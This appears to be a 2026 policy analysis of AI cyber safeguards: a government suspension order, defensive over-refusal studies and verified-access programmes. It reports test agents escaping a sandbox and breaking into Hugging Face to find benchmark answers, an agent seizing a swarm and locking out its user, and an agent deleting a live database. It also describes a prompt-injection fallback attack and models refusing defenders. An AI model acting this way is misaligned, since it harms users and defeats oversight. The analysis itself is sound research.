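Anthropic had set out its main objection on the night of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It argued that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor. The company later tried the same tasks on other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.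 On these results, an attacker would have gained nothing from Fable 5 that other models did not offer.

This is good evidence about the software flaws Amazon reported, but weaker evidence about the technique. A bypass demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. To find out, a tester would have to use it on software whose vulnerabilities only a Mythos-class model can detect. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but doesn't describe a test of this kind in its account. The company also wasn't a neutral judge, since it had filed for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier. Anthropic lists writing exploits among the things Fable 5 should refuse, so in one case the technique did bypass an intended safeguard, even if the result was harmless.

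Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. He said such assessments come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. But Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary of their opinion includes no scores or description of the tests.

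The two accounts are compatible, because strong safeguards can still leave more risk than a government will accept in such a capable model. But it is unclear when CAISI formed its view of the original safeguards. If CAISI already thought highly of them on 12 June, the department has yet to explain why it overrode that view. If CAISI reached its view during the shutdown, the government acted before evaluating the safeguards. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

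### The terms of the return

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that his letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, so the controls could return even if Anthropic kept every commitment.

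The measures in the case had very different legal force:

| Measure | Who decided on it | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for access by foreign nationals, 12 to 30 June | Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Shutdown for all users | Anthropic, in order to comply | The penalties for letting a foreigner through |
| The three commitments in the June letter | Anthropic, in talks with the department | The department's power to reimpose controls |
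| New cyber classifier | Anthropic, working with the government | Pressure to get the controls lifted |
| Extra staff and computing power for government testing and research | Anthropic | A public promise |
| 30-day retention of customer data | Anthropic, before the order | Company policy |

The new classifier is the hardest of these to categorise. It is not among the three commitments, and Anthropic trained it to block what the company considered routine defensive work. But the government was closely involved, and Anthropic had little freedom to relaunch without a fix. Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, justified the withdrawal by the risks "now presented" by the models.

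Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on the technique. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### Who lost what

Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days, without warning. The loss was limited for most users, because Anthropic's other models kept working and Fable 5 had already been passing the riskier security requests to Opus 4.8. The Glasswing partners lost more, because they lost access to Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's account no other model could match at finding vulnerabilities. Amazon's discovery was also a poor reason to cut them off, since Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for them. The first partners waited two weeks to get access back, and on 30 June Anthropic was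 still negotiating access for others in the US and abroad.

Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering defensive work. If attackers broke into a system because its defenders had lost their tool, that would be what Graham and Wiener call a risk offset, because a measure against cyberattacks would have made some cyberattacks easier. The interruption to defensive work is credible, but nobody has publicly identified a break-in that resulted from it.

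**False positives.** False positives increased after 1 July. This is an observed effect, since Anthropic admitted it against its own interest, but the company didn't publish the size of the increase. It mainly affects programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute. Fallback to Opus 4.8 reduces the loss, but some users may switch to other companies' models. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

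**Stored data.** Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models at launch, so the order did not cause it. The company uses the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find false positives. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it. But if a business sends confidential code, a thief could still steal the stored copy or an official could demand it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring now sits close to "potential government visibility". Anthropic's later promise to report malicious activity to the government makes that concern more concrete, though harm from the retention is so far only a possibility.

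An order like this could also change how developers and researchers behave before the next one. If a finding that the developer considers trivial can take a product off the market, the developer has a reason to block far more requests than the danger justifies. A researcher whose employer or customers depend on the model has a reason not to report a jailbreak. The new classifier is one observed case of a developer blocking more than it thought necessary. There is no comparable evidence of researchers withholding reports, and it would be hard to get because unfiled reports leave no record.

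To encourage reporting, Anthropic opened a channel for researchers to submit jailbreaks and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Scores run from 0 to 4 and depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors, and Amazon's technique would score 0 by Anthropic's account of it. A shared scale could reassure both developers and researchers, but only if the government also used it to decide when to intervene.

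### The classifier since July

The cyber classifier changed again on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that all users may now search source code for vulnerabilities, which is close to what Amazon's researchers had to trick Fable 5 into doing in June. It also reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, although the classifier still triggers more often than the one on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. It also mentions a new option for business customers that Anthropic considers as protective as storing no data. Anthropic had separately narrowed its biology safeguards in August.

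All these figures come from Anthropic. Independent tests give only a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 with fallback switched on scored four points above Opus 4.8, the next-best model, on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the safeguards left at least part of its advantage intact. Tech Jack Solutions, a less reliable source, reports that fallback occurred in 2% of Artificial Analysis's benchmark runs. Both results predate the July classifier, and an average over general tasks doesn't show how the safeguards affect someone who works on security all day.

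Wrongly flagging a request also does less harm as the fallback model improves. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 completes 70% of the tasks on a coding test, compared with 70.5% for Fable 5, at less than half the price per task. A programmer whose request went to Opus 5 would barely notice the difference on similar work.

The missing experiment is to give Fable 5 the same harmless coding and debugging tasks under the June, July and September classifiers, then count the fallbacks and failed tasks. Only Anthropic can run it in full, because outsiders have no access to the retired classifiers.

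### What the order may have prevented

No public evidence shows that the order stopped an attack. It probably achieved very little against the technique in Amazon's report. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could have switched to another model, so *s* in the formula from the first section is close to 1 and the benefit is close to zero.

The order makes more sense as protection against jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful tasks, and failed to find one. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial, and Anthropic thought someone would probably succeed eventually. An attacker who found one in June would have had help that no other public model could match. The shutdown removed that danger while it lasted.

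Nobody has the numbers needed to judge whether the order was worth the disruption. If, for example, the outage cost users $100 million and a serious attack would have cost $10 billion, the order would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of such an attack by more than one percentage point. If the attack would have cost $1 billion, the reduction would have to exceed ten percentage points. The reduction includes only the risk avoided during those 19 days and any risk that the new classifier and Anthropic's commitments removed afterwards.

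Officials can reasonably act before they have such estimates, because a company can restore access to a model within weeks, but no one can undo the theft of data or the sabotage of a power station. Three days after the release, the government could not have known how widely Amazon's technique would work, and someone might have been harmed while it waited for proof. Officials may also have had intelligence that they couldn't publish. Baran reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns as well. The department changed its position as it learned more, as anyone acting on incomplete evidence should.

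That reasoning supports a short, narrow pause better than this order. The department could have let vetted American defenders use Mythos 5 from the start, as it eventually did. It could have asked Anthropic to send every security request to Opus 4.8 until the company had a fix. Nationality was also a crude way to identify attackers, since the directive as written blocked a Canadian engineer's access but not an American criminal's. Lutnick made the requirement last "until further notice", and the members of Congress had to ask what Anthropic would need to do to get it lifted.

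Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a transparent legal process based on technical facts. An executive order of 2 June had already called for developers to voluntarily give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release. Problems found at that stage are much easier to fix because no customer depends on the model yet. But early testing can still miss problems. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and Amazon's report still came as a surprise.

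## Security teams refused help while under attack

Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, engineers at Hugging Face found that commercial AI models would not help them investigate a break-in at the company. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a swarm of AI agents entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal server clusters over a weekend. The swarm left a log of more than 17,000 events.

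The responders wanted AI models to read that log and produce a timeline of the attack, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading models offered as online services. But the log contained real attack commands, exploit code and remnants of the channel that controlled the agents, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

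Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it contained, on Hugging Face's systems. The company now advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It wrote that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hugging Face did not name the models that refused to help it. In June, the US government had pressed for tighter cyber safeguards through its directive to Anthropic and, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), through a request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the models' names, outsiders cannot tell whether that pressure led to the block. No known law or order required the providers to refuse this work, and Anthropic's own list counts incident response as harmless. If Anthropic's classifier was involved, its block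 was a false positive by the company's own standard.

The disclosure is good evidence that the lockout happened, but it contains little about the harm. Hugging Face doesn't report how much time it lost, or that the intruder did more damage in the meantime. The company also had a reason to publicise the story, because its business depends on open models.

A similar case followed in October. SBS News' *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a Korean summary of an Axios report, describes a breach at OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent. Hackers stole some customers' access keys for AI services and kept attacking for 48 hours. Co-creator Dax Raad said that the leading models helped with the investigation at first but then began to refuse, reportedly when the work reached code that might be malicious. OpenCode later got access to an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders less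 restricted models.

### Which safeguards the attacker had

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued after the attack that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. "Attackers are already using agents, and they obviously don't respect any guardrails," he told Forlini. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Forlini's article appeared on 20 July, when no public source had identified the attacker.

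The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing both on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's solutions.

To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse cyber requests and switched off the classifiers that screen for dangerous cyber activity in its products. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the models also lacked the system prompts (standing instructions) and automatic review used in production. The main remaining safeguard was isolation from the internet, which the agents got around through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with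 software packages.

Delangue was therefore right that no guardrails had stopped this attacker, but that was because the developer had turned them off, not because a criminal had jailbroken a public model or downloaded an open one. This weakens his argument, because the incident is no evidence that criminals easily get past the safeguards on public models. It also provides some evidence of what those safeguards prevent.

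OpenAI maintains in its report that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe, but this is the company's judgment of its own product. Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity by agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

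The defenders still faced restrictions that their attacker did not. The providers' safeguards slowed the response to this attack without reducing the attack itself, which is a risk offset in Graham and Wiener's terms.

### How often models refuse defenders

Two incidents can't establish how common such refusals are. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working computer systems against professional hackers. The researchers, all at Scale AI, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A program searched each reply for typical refusal phrases, such as "I can't help".

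| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening (closing off ways to attack a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |

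Claude refused 19.5% of prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Prompts with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" drew 2.72 times as many refusals as prompts without them, but the models were responding to more than forbidden words. The researchers trained two programs to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program that used attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while the one that used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to refuse requests that are similar in meaning to harmful ones, as defensive requests often are.

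Surprisingly, students who wrote that they were on the defending team, or that the exercise was official, got more refusals. The researchers suggest that such claims of authorisation mark a request as sensitive, or that the models have learned to associate them with jailbreaks. When they removed the claims and kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

These comparisons rest on fewer prompts than the total suggests. The published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained the attack vocabulary and about 135 claimed authorisation. Campbell and colleagues highlight a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both, but that group must have had only about ten prompts. The rewriting test is better evidence because it compares reworded prompts with their originals. But a model's answers vary between attempts, and the paper reports no control in which the researchers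 sent the original prompts again, so some of the refusals might have disappeared without the rewriting.

The program that counted refusals also made mistakes. It counted any reply containing "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" as a refusal, although a helpful explanation of malware could easily contain either phrase. In a check of 200 replies, it found refusals in 50% and human readers found them in 35%. The paper concludes that its rates are upper bounds. But the program flagged only 12.2% of the full dataset, so the sample can't be typical and isn't a sound basis for correcting the overall figure. The paper includes vague, unhelpful answers in the 12.2%, while its authors' other account, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describes the figure as outright refusals alone.

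Not every refusal was clearly a mistake. To train a competition team, one student asked for a tool that an attacker would also want, one that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds.

The study shows that these models refused a noticeable share of defensive requests. It is a poor guide to the refusal rate in 2026 because the models date from 2024, the users were students, and each exchange was a single prompt and reply. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result, so the study doesn't show whether refusals made any team's defence worse.

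### Why log analysis had no refusals

The 0% for log analysis is compatible with Hugging Face's experience, even though its team was analysing a log, because Campbell and colleagues' sorting method could put such requests in other categories. A program assigned each prompt to the first of eight categories whose keywords it contained, and log analysis came last. A request to search a log for signs of an "exploit" therefore counted as vulnerability assessment, and one that mentioned a "breach" counted as incident response. Only prompts with none of the earlier categories' keywords could count as log analysis, and Campbell also attributes the zero to the lack of attack-like language in these prompts.

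Hugging Face's log was full of such language because the attacker had written it. The study's rules would almost certainly have put a request that included the log in another category. The two results are consistent if refusals depend on the material as well as the task. A model may read a routine server log but refuse to read one that records an attack, which is when a defender most needs help.

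The refusals in the study and those Hugging Face encountered may also have different mechanisms. The study recorded what the models wrote, so it mainly measured refusal training. Hugging Face describes safety guardrails that blocked its requests, which could mean separate classifiers that read the input. A stolen password or a line of exploit code looks the same to such a classifier whether the sender wrote it or found it on a hacked server.

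As a remedy, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes scoring requests on five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm that attack could do, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex the task is. A timeline of a finished attack would probably do well on these criteria, because it would tell the attacker little new and help the victim a great deal. A working exploit for an unfixed flaw would do much worse, even if a defender asked for it.

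### What blocked attackers can use instead

How much blocking a model helps depends on what attackers can do without it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

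AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on that test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected company.

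An attacker who switches may save money. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but repeating the request a few times got an answer.

Open models could again fall further behind. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't assume that open models will match them on the same schedule. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The open-weight Kimi K3 helped with exploits without refusing and beat GLM-5.2, but it remained far behind the leading US models at attacking software.

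These results suggest that *s*, the share of blocked attackers who switch and do the same harm, varies greatly with the task. It may be close to 1 for tasks GLM-5.2 can do, at least among attackers who know how to run it, but may stay close to zero for several months for tasks that only the newest closed models can do. A block on the newest models therefore mostly delays attackers. AISI describes the gap as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare, but they can't make much use of it if the same block stops them from using those systems for security work.

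Defenders can also switch models, as Hugging Face did. Its loss was smaller because GLM-5.2 could do the work. But attackers can choose and test a model before they strike. A company that is first refused during a break-in has to find the hardware, install a model and check its answers while the intruder may still be inside. Hugging Face has staff who do this work professionally, but a regional hospital or a small manufacturer usually doesn't.

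### Verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer looser cyber safeguards to people whose identity and work they have checked. These programmes are company policy, although the US government helps to review applications for Anthropic's highest level. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
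|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users | None |

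Even approved users may run into some refusals. The higher levels require more proof. A small testing firm without accreditation or a similar credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work.

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI later added more levels, and SecurityBrief describes an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. As of June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered most approved defenders GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards and reserved a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for work such as authorised break-in tests. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen security more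 widely. The terms don't specify how long a review takes.

Two days is a long time to wait for help during a break-in. In mid-July, when Hugging Face needed help, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days, according to its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. A team that discovered an intrusion on Monday 13 July and applied at once could have hoped for an answer on Wednesday. GLM-5.2 finished Hugging Face's analysis in hours. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after discovering that OpenAI's own agents were responsible for the break-in. The published terms of the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes describe no emergency route for a company already under attack.

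**Privacy.** An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal details and confirm that they follow certain security practices. Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain their data to look for misuse. For an incident responder, that data may include customer records and working passwords, which Hugging Face was glad to keep in-house.

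Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a planned alternative that stores the data in cloud systems the customer controls, which would reduce the loss of privacy for the large organisations that qualify. OpenAI doesn't promise members zero data retention by default either. Its application form for companies, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, requires a government ID check. It also makes the customer cover OpenAI's losses, without the usual cap on liability, if someone misuses the customer's access in breach of the terms.

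Anthropic's programme is closed to users of its free plan, and individuals can't get the two higher levels however skilled they are. An earlier version of the *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organisation might not qualify, such as Anthropic being unable to confirm the organisation's identity or fearing that a government could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

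Many small companies hire a security firm when they are attacked, but Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only work on a member's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval. That approval takes about a week, so the companies with the weakest defences may depend on responders who are still waiting for it. OpenAI allows members to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but bars them from extending their access to customers.

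Verified access solves the problem Campbell and colleagues found with claims of authorisation. Anyone can make a false claim in a prompt, but a developer can check a user's identity once and attach the result to the account. Verified access works best for established security teams that enrol before they need it. Neither programme's terms give the share of applicants turned away or how often approved users are still blocked, so outsiders can't tell how much of the refusal problem it removes.

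### The case for strict blocks

The best reason to keep strict blocks for everyone else is that attackers also claim to be defenders. Cisco Talos, a team that studies cyberattacks, examined prompts that real attackers had sent to AI coding tools. Most of the time, simply claiming permission was enough to make the model comply, according to IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*. This seems to conflict with the finding that claims of authorisation increase refusals, but a claim may make refusal more likely on average and still succeed often enough to be worth trying. If developers responded to defenders' complaints by trusting such claims more, they would also make the tactic more effective for attackers.

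The newest models also give attackers help that is hard to replace. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three researchers from the firm Hacktron got into some ChatGPT users' accounts. Claude Opus 4.8 helped them find flaws in the software behind OpenAI's community forum, but they couldn't use it to exploit those flaws. Anthropic released Opus 5 that night, and they succeeded the next day. The job took less than three days, and one researcher estimated that he would have needed two to three months alone. They were looking for flaws that OpenAI would pay them to report, but criminals could use the same help. If one generation of models makes that much difference, keeping criminals away from the newest one for even a few months is valuable.

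Safeguards can still be useful when a rival company offers none. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, IBM engineer Jeff Crume accepts that the defenders of guardrails are fighting "a losing battle" but thinks it is still worth fighting. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed at the level of models that Anthropic released before Mythos Preview. Those results don't support the IBM article's description of GLM-5.2 as equal to Mythos on benchmarks, which would make it an almost complete substitute.

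Mistakenly helping an attacker can also do more harm than mistakenly refusing a responder. The attacker may steal data from thousands of companies, while the responder usually loses hours and can turn to another model or a human expert. But as the first section's formula shows, this argument depends on how many harmless requests a developer blocks for each attack it prevents, and no developer has published that ratio for cyber requests.

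The argument is much stronger for writing new exploits than for reading the log of an attack that has already happened. An attacker could still submit the log of a failed break-in and ask what went wrong. But GLM-5.2 can already read such logs, so blocking the request on a hosted model does little to stop the attacker and may delay the victim's response by hours. Anthropic's levels now roughly follow this distinction, with incident response at the easiest level to reach and exploit development at a higher one.

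A company that hasn't enrolled when the attack begins is harder to help. A developer could run a check that takes minutes, then grant the company temporary, closely monitored access to log and malware analysis. Criminals would claim emergencies too, so the check would have to prove that the applicant runs the affected systems. An email from the company's domain would not be enough, because an intruder who has stolen the staff's passwords could send one.

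## Agents that refuse by acting against their user

The commercial models that failed Hugging Face only stopped helping. In November 2026, Simeon Campos reported that after his cofounder asked an AI agent at their startup about an old security flaw, the agent took control of the company's other agents and locked the cofounder out. Campos concluded that safeguards against misuse can make a model act against its own users, and he thinks developers should probably remove most of those covering cybersecurity.

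### The lockout

The cofounder is David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher better known as Davidad. The company is building a security product and uses a swarm of AI agents. According to Campos's first account, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #196*, Davidad wanted to test the product, so he asked about replicating an old vulnerability. The question set off content filters, which stopped the swarm's lead agent. An agent running on OpenAI's Astra 6.2 took over the swarm, froze the lead agent and locked Davidad out of his main interface with the swarm.

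*AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), an essay that cites the incident second-hand, describes a lockout of more than 24 hours from the company's whole AI system. Campos's wording is narrower, since someone who loses his main interface may still have another way in.

In Graham and Wiener's terms, this was a risk transformation. The filters exist to protect potential victims of hacking, but the startup lost control of its own agents. The account comes from the affected company and covers one event. An investigator would need the messages the agents exchanged and a list of each agent's permissions to establish why the second agent acted.

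### The proposed tradeoff between misuse and misalignment

Campos, writing as simeon_c (2026), gave his explanation on 22 November in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*. He argues that reducing misuse can increase *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that a system's operators do not want.

Campos argues that a public model has to withstand elaborate deceptions, because some users who want help with a biological weapon keep trying after it refuses. He thinks no human resists manipulation nearly as well as current models do, and that anyone who did would have to be deeply paranoid. He infers that training a model to this standard makes it suspicious of anything near the forbidden subject, including honest requests. An agent that regards its user as an enemy may then go beyond refusing and try to keep control of the situation, an example of what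 Campos calls "Omohundro drives". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.

Campos calls the result "local traumas", but the argument doesn't depend on models feeling anything. If it is correct, a model will act against its user more often the closer a task is to a subject on which the developer trained it to resist misuse.

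The argument is weakest where it moves from refusal to hostility. Declining a request is different from locking someone's account, and refusal training would lead to the second only if it taught the model a general attitude toward the user, beyond a response to certain requests. The comparison with a paranoid person makes this easy to imagine but is not evidence that it happens.

Campos also doubts that the cyber safeguards achieve enough to justify this risk. He says skilled attackers have got around them to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in several serious attacks. He accepts that removing the safeguards would give unskilled attackers more help, but argues that companies could improve their defences faster and are more likely to obey the law.

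He would therefore remove the vast majority of cyber safeguards, including both those trained into the model and the filters that stop an agent mid-task, alongside a large effort to strengthen defences. For biology, he would keep the separate classifiers but remove the safeguards that change the model's values. He calls this his "current best guess", but it is more drastic than his advice elsewhere in the post that the best policy probably lies between the extremes and that developers should tune it by experiment.

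The safeguards Campos wants to remove are mostly company policy, and he doesn't attribute them to a law or government order. He partly blames AI safety researchers, including himself, for emphasizing misuse so strongly, which politicians find easier to understand than misalignment.

### Other explanations for the lockout

The second agent may have misapplied an ordinary security procedure. When a company suspects that an intruder has taken over an account, its staff isolate the affected machine and suspend the account. An agent that saw a request to reproduce an exploit, followed by the sudden failure of the lead agent, could have mistaken this for a break-in. Freezing the lead agent and locking out Davidad would then have been the standard response. Poor judgement and too much authority would be enough to explain these actions, without any lasting hostility from the agent's training.

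The problem could also lie in how the agents worked together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written before the lockout, argues that safety properties often don't carry over from individual agents to groups, and warns that misalignment that arises during a task may spread across copies of a model. In Campos's swarm, a filter that safely stops an agent working alone left a gap in the chain of command, which another agent filled.

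Agents also exceed their authority when no safeguard has blocked them. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a mismatch in its login details during a routine task in a test environment. According to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database and latest backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the most recent backup the company could recover was three months old.

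The agent later wrote what Crane called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. But in both the deletion and the lockout, an agent could do something drastic without a person's approval. PocketOS's agent had found an access key, unrelated to its task, that allowed it to delete the volume, and the hosting company's system didn't ask for confirmation.

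A company can fix that without working out why the agents behaved as they did. If Campos's agents had needed a human's permission to change anyone's access, an agent that became suspicious could have raised an alarm but couldn't have locked Davidad out. Requiring permission slows the agents down a little but doesn't change the model's safeguards.

### Destructive refusal

hadad accepts that models must refuse some requests and objects only to how some agents do it. The essay calls a refusal *destructive* if it actively harms the user, and gives two examples besides the lockout. An agent may write notes into the memory files that other agents read, so that they won't complete the task either. A system may also switch to a weaker model when someone attacks it, because the attack contains material about hacking.

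The last example is a risk of fallback, the arrangement Anthropic chose for Fable 5. In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, hoping that an agent will read and obey them. The attacker can also add exploit code to the page so that, when the agent opens it, the safeguard classifier flags the code and passes the task to an older model, which may be easier to trick into following the hidden instructions. hadad doesn't give a success rate for this attack, which would depend on how much easier the fallback model is to trick.

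Third parties can exploit destructive refusals in the same way. If an agent locks out users who appear to be criminals, an attacker only has to make an innocent user look like one, for instance by planting a file or sending a carefully written email. In hadad's hypothetical case, routine maintenance of a hospital's patient records sets off a false alarm, and the agent locks the records while doctors are performing procedures. The staff might not be able to talk the agent out of it, because developers train models to resist urgent appeals, which jailbreakers also use.

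hadad argues that an agent should therefore stop, tell the user that a safeguard has flagged the task, and do nothing more. The provider may still close an account or, in severe cases, contact the authorities, but the agent should not make that decision. Destructive refusals would do little to restrain criminals, who can run an agent on an isolated virtual machine where it has nothing important to lock. Customers, meanwhile, might leave the most careful developers for less careful ones whose agents never cause outages. That would be substitution by legitimate users, who would end up with less safe systems.

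Stopping can also be dangerous. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave some patients' files in neither the old system nor the new one. The trouble in Campos's swarm also began when a filter stopped an agent. An attacker can also plant material that makes an agent stop, so hadad's rule reduces the damage from a planted trigger but does not eliminate it. A good design would bring the work to a safe state, alert a named person and tell the other agents not to take over.

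Some automatic lockouts are also useful. Most customers want their bank to freeze a card after suspicious purchases, but the bank sets the rule in advance and gives them a way to restore access. A company could likewise authorise a security agent to suspend accounts under stated conditions. That would be consistent with hadad's main concern, which is an agent that overrides the person it works for on its own judgement.

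### How narrow training spreads

Both Campos and hadad assume that what a model learns in one area can change its behaviour elsewhere. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without disclosing it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some answers praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice to a bored user. They called this *emergent misalignment* because they had trained the model only to write insecure code.

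They compared several versions of the training on eight selected questions, with another model judging the answers:

| Training given to GPT-4o | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | Almost none |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code, with no explanation | About 20% |
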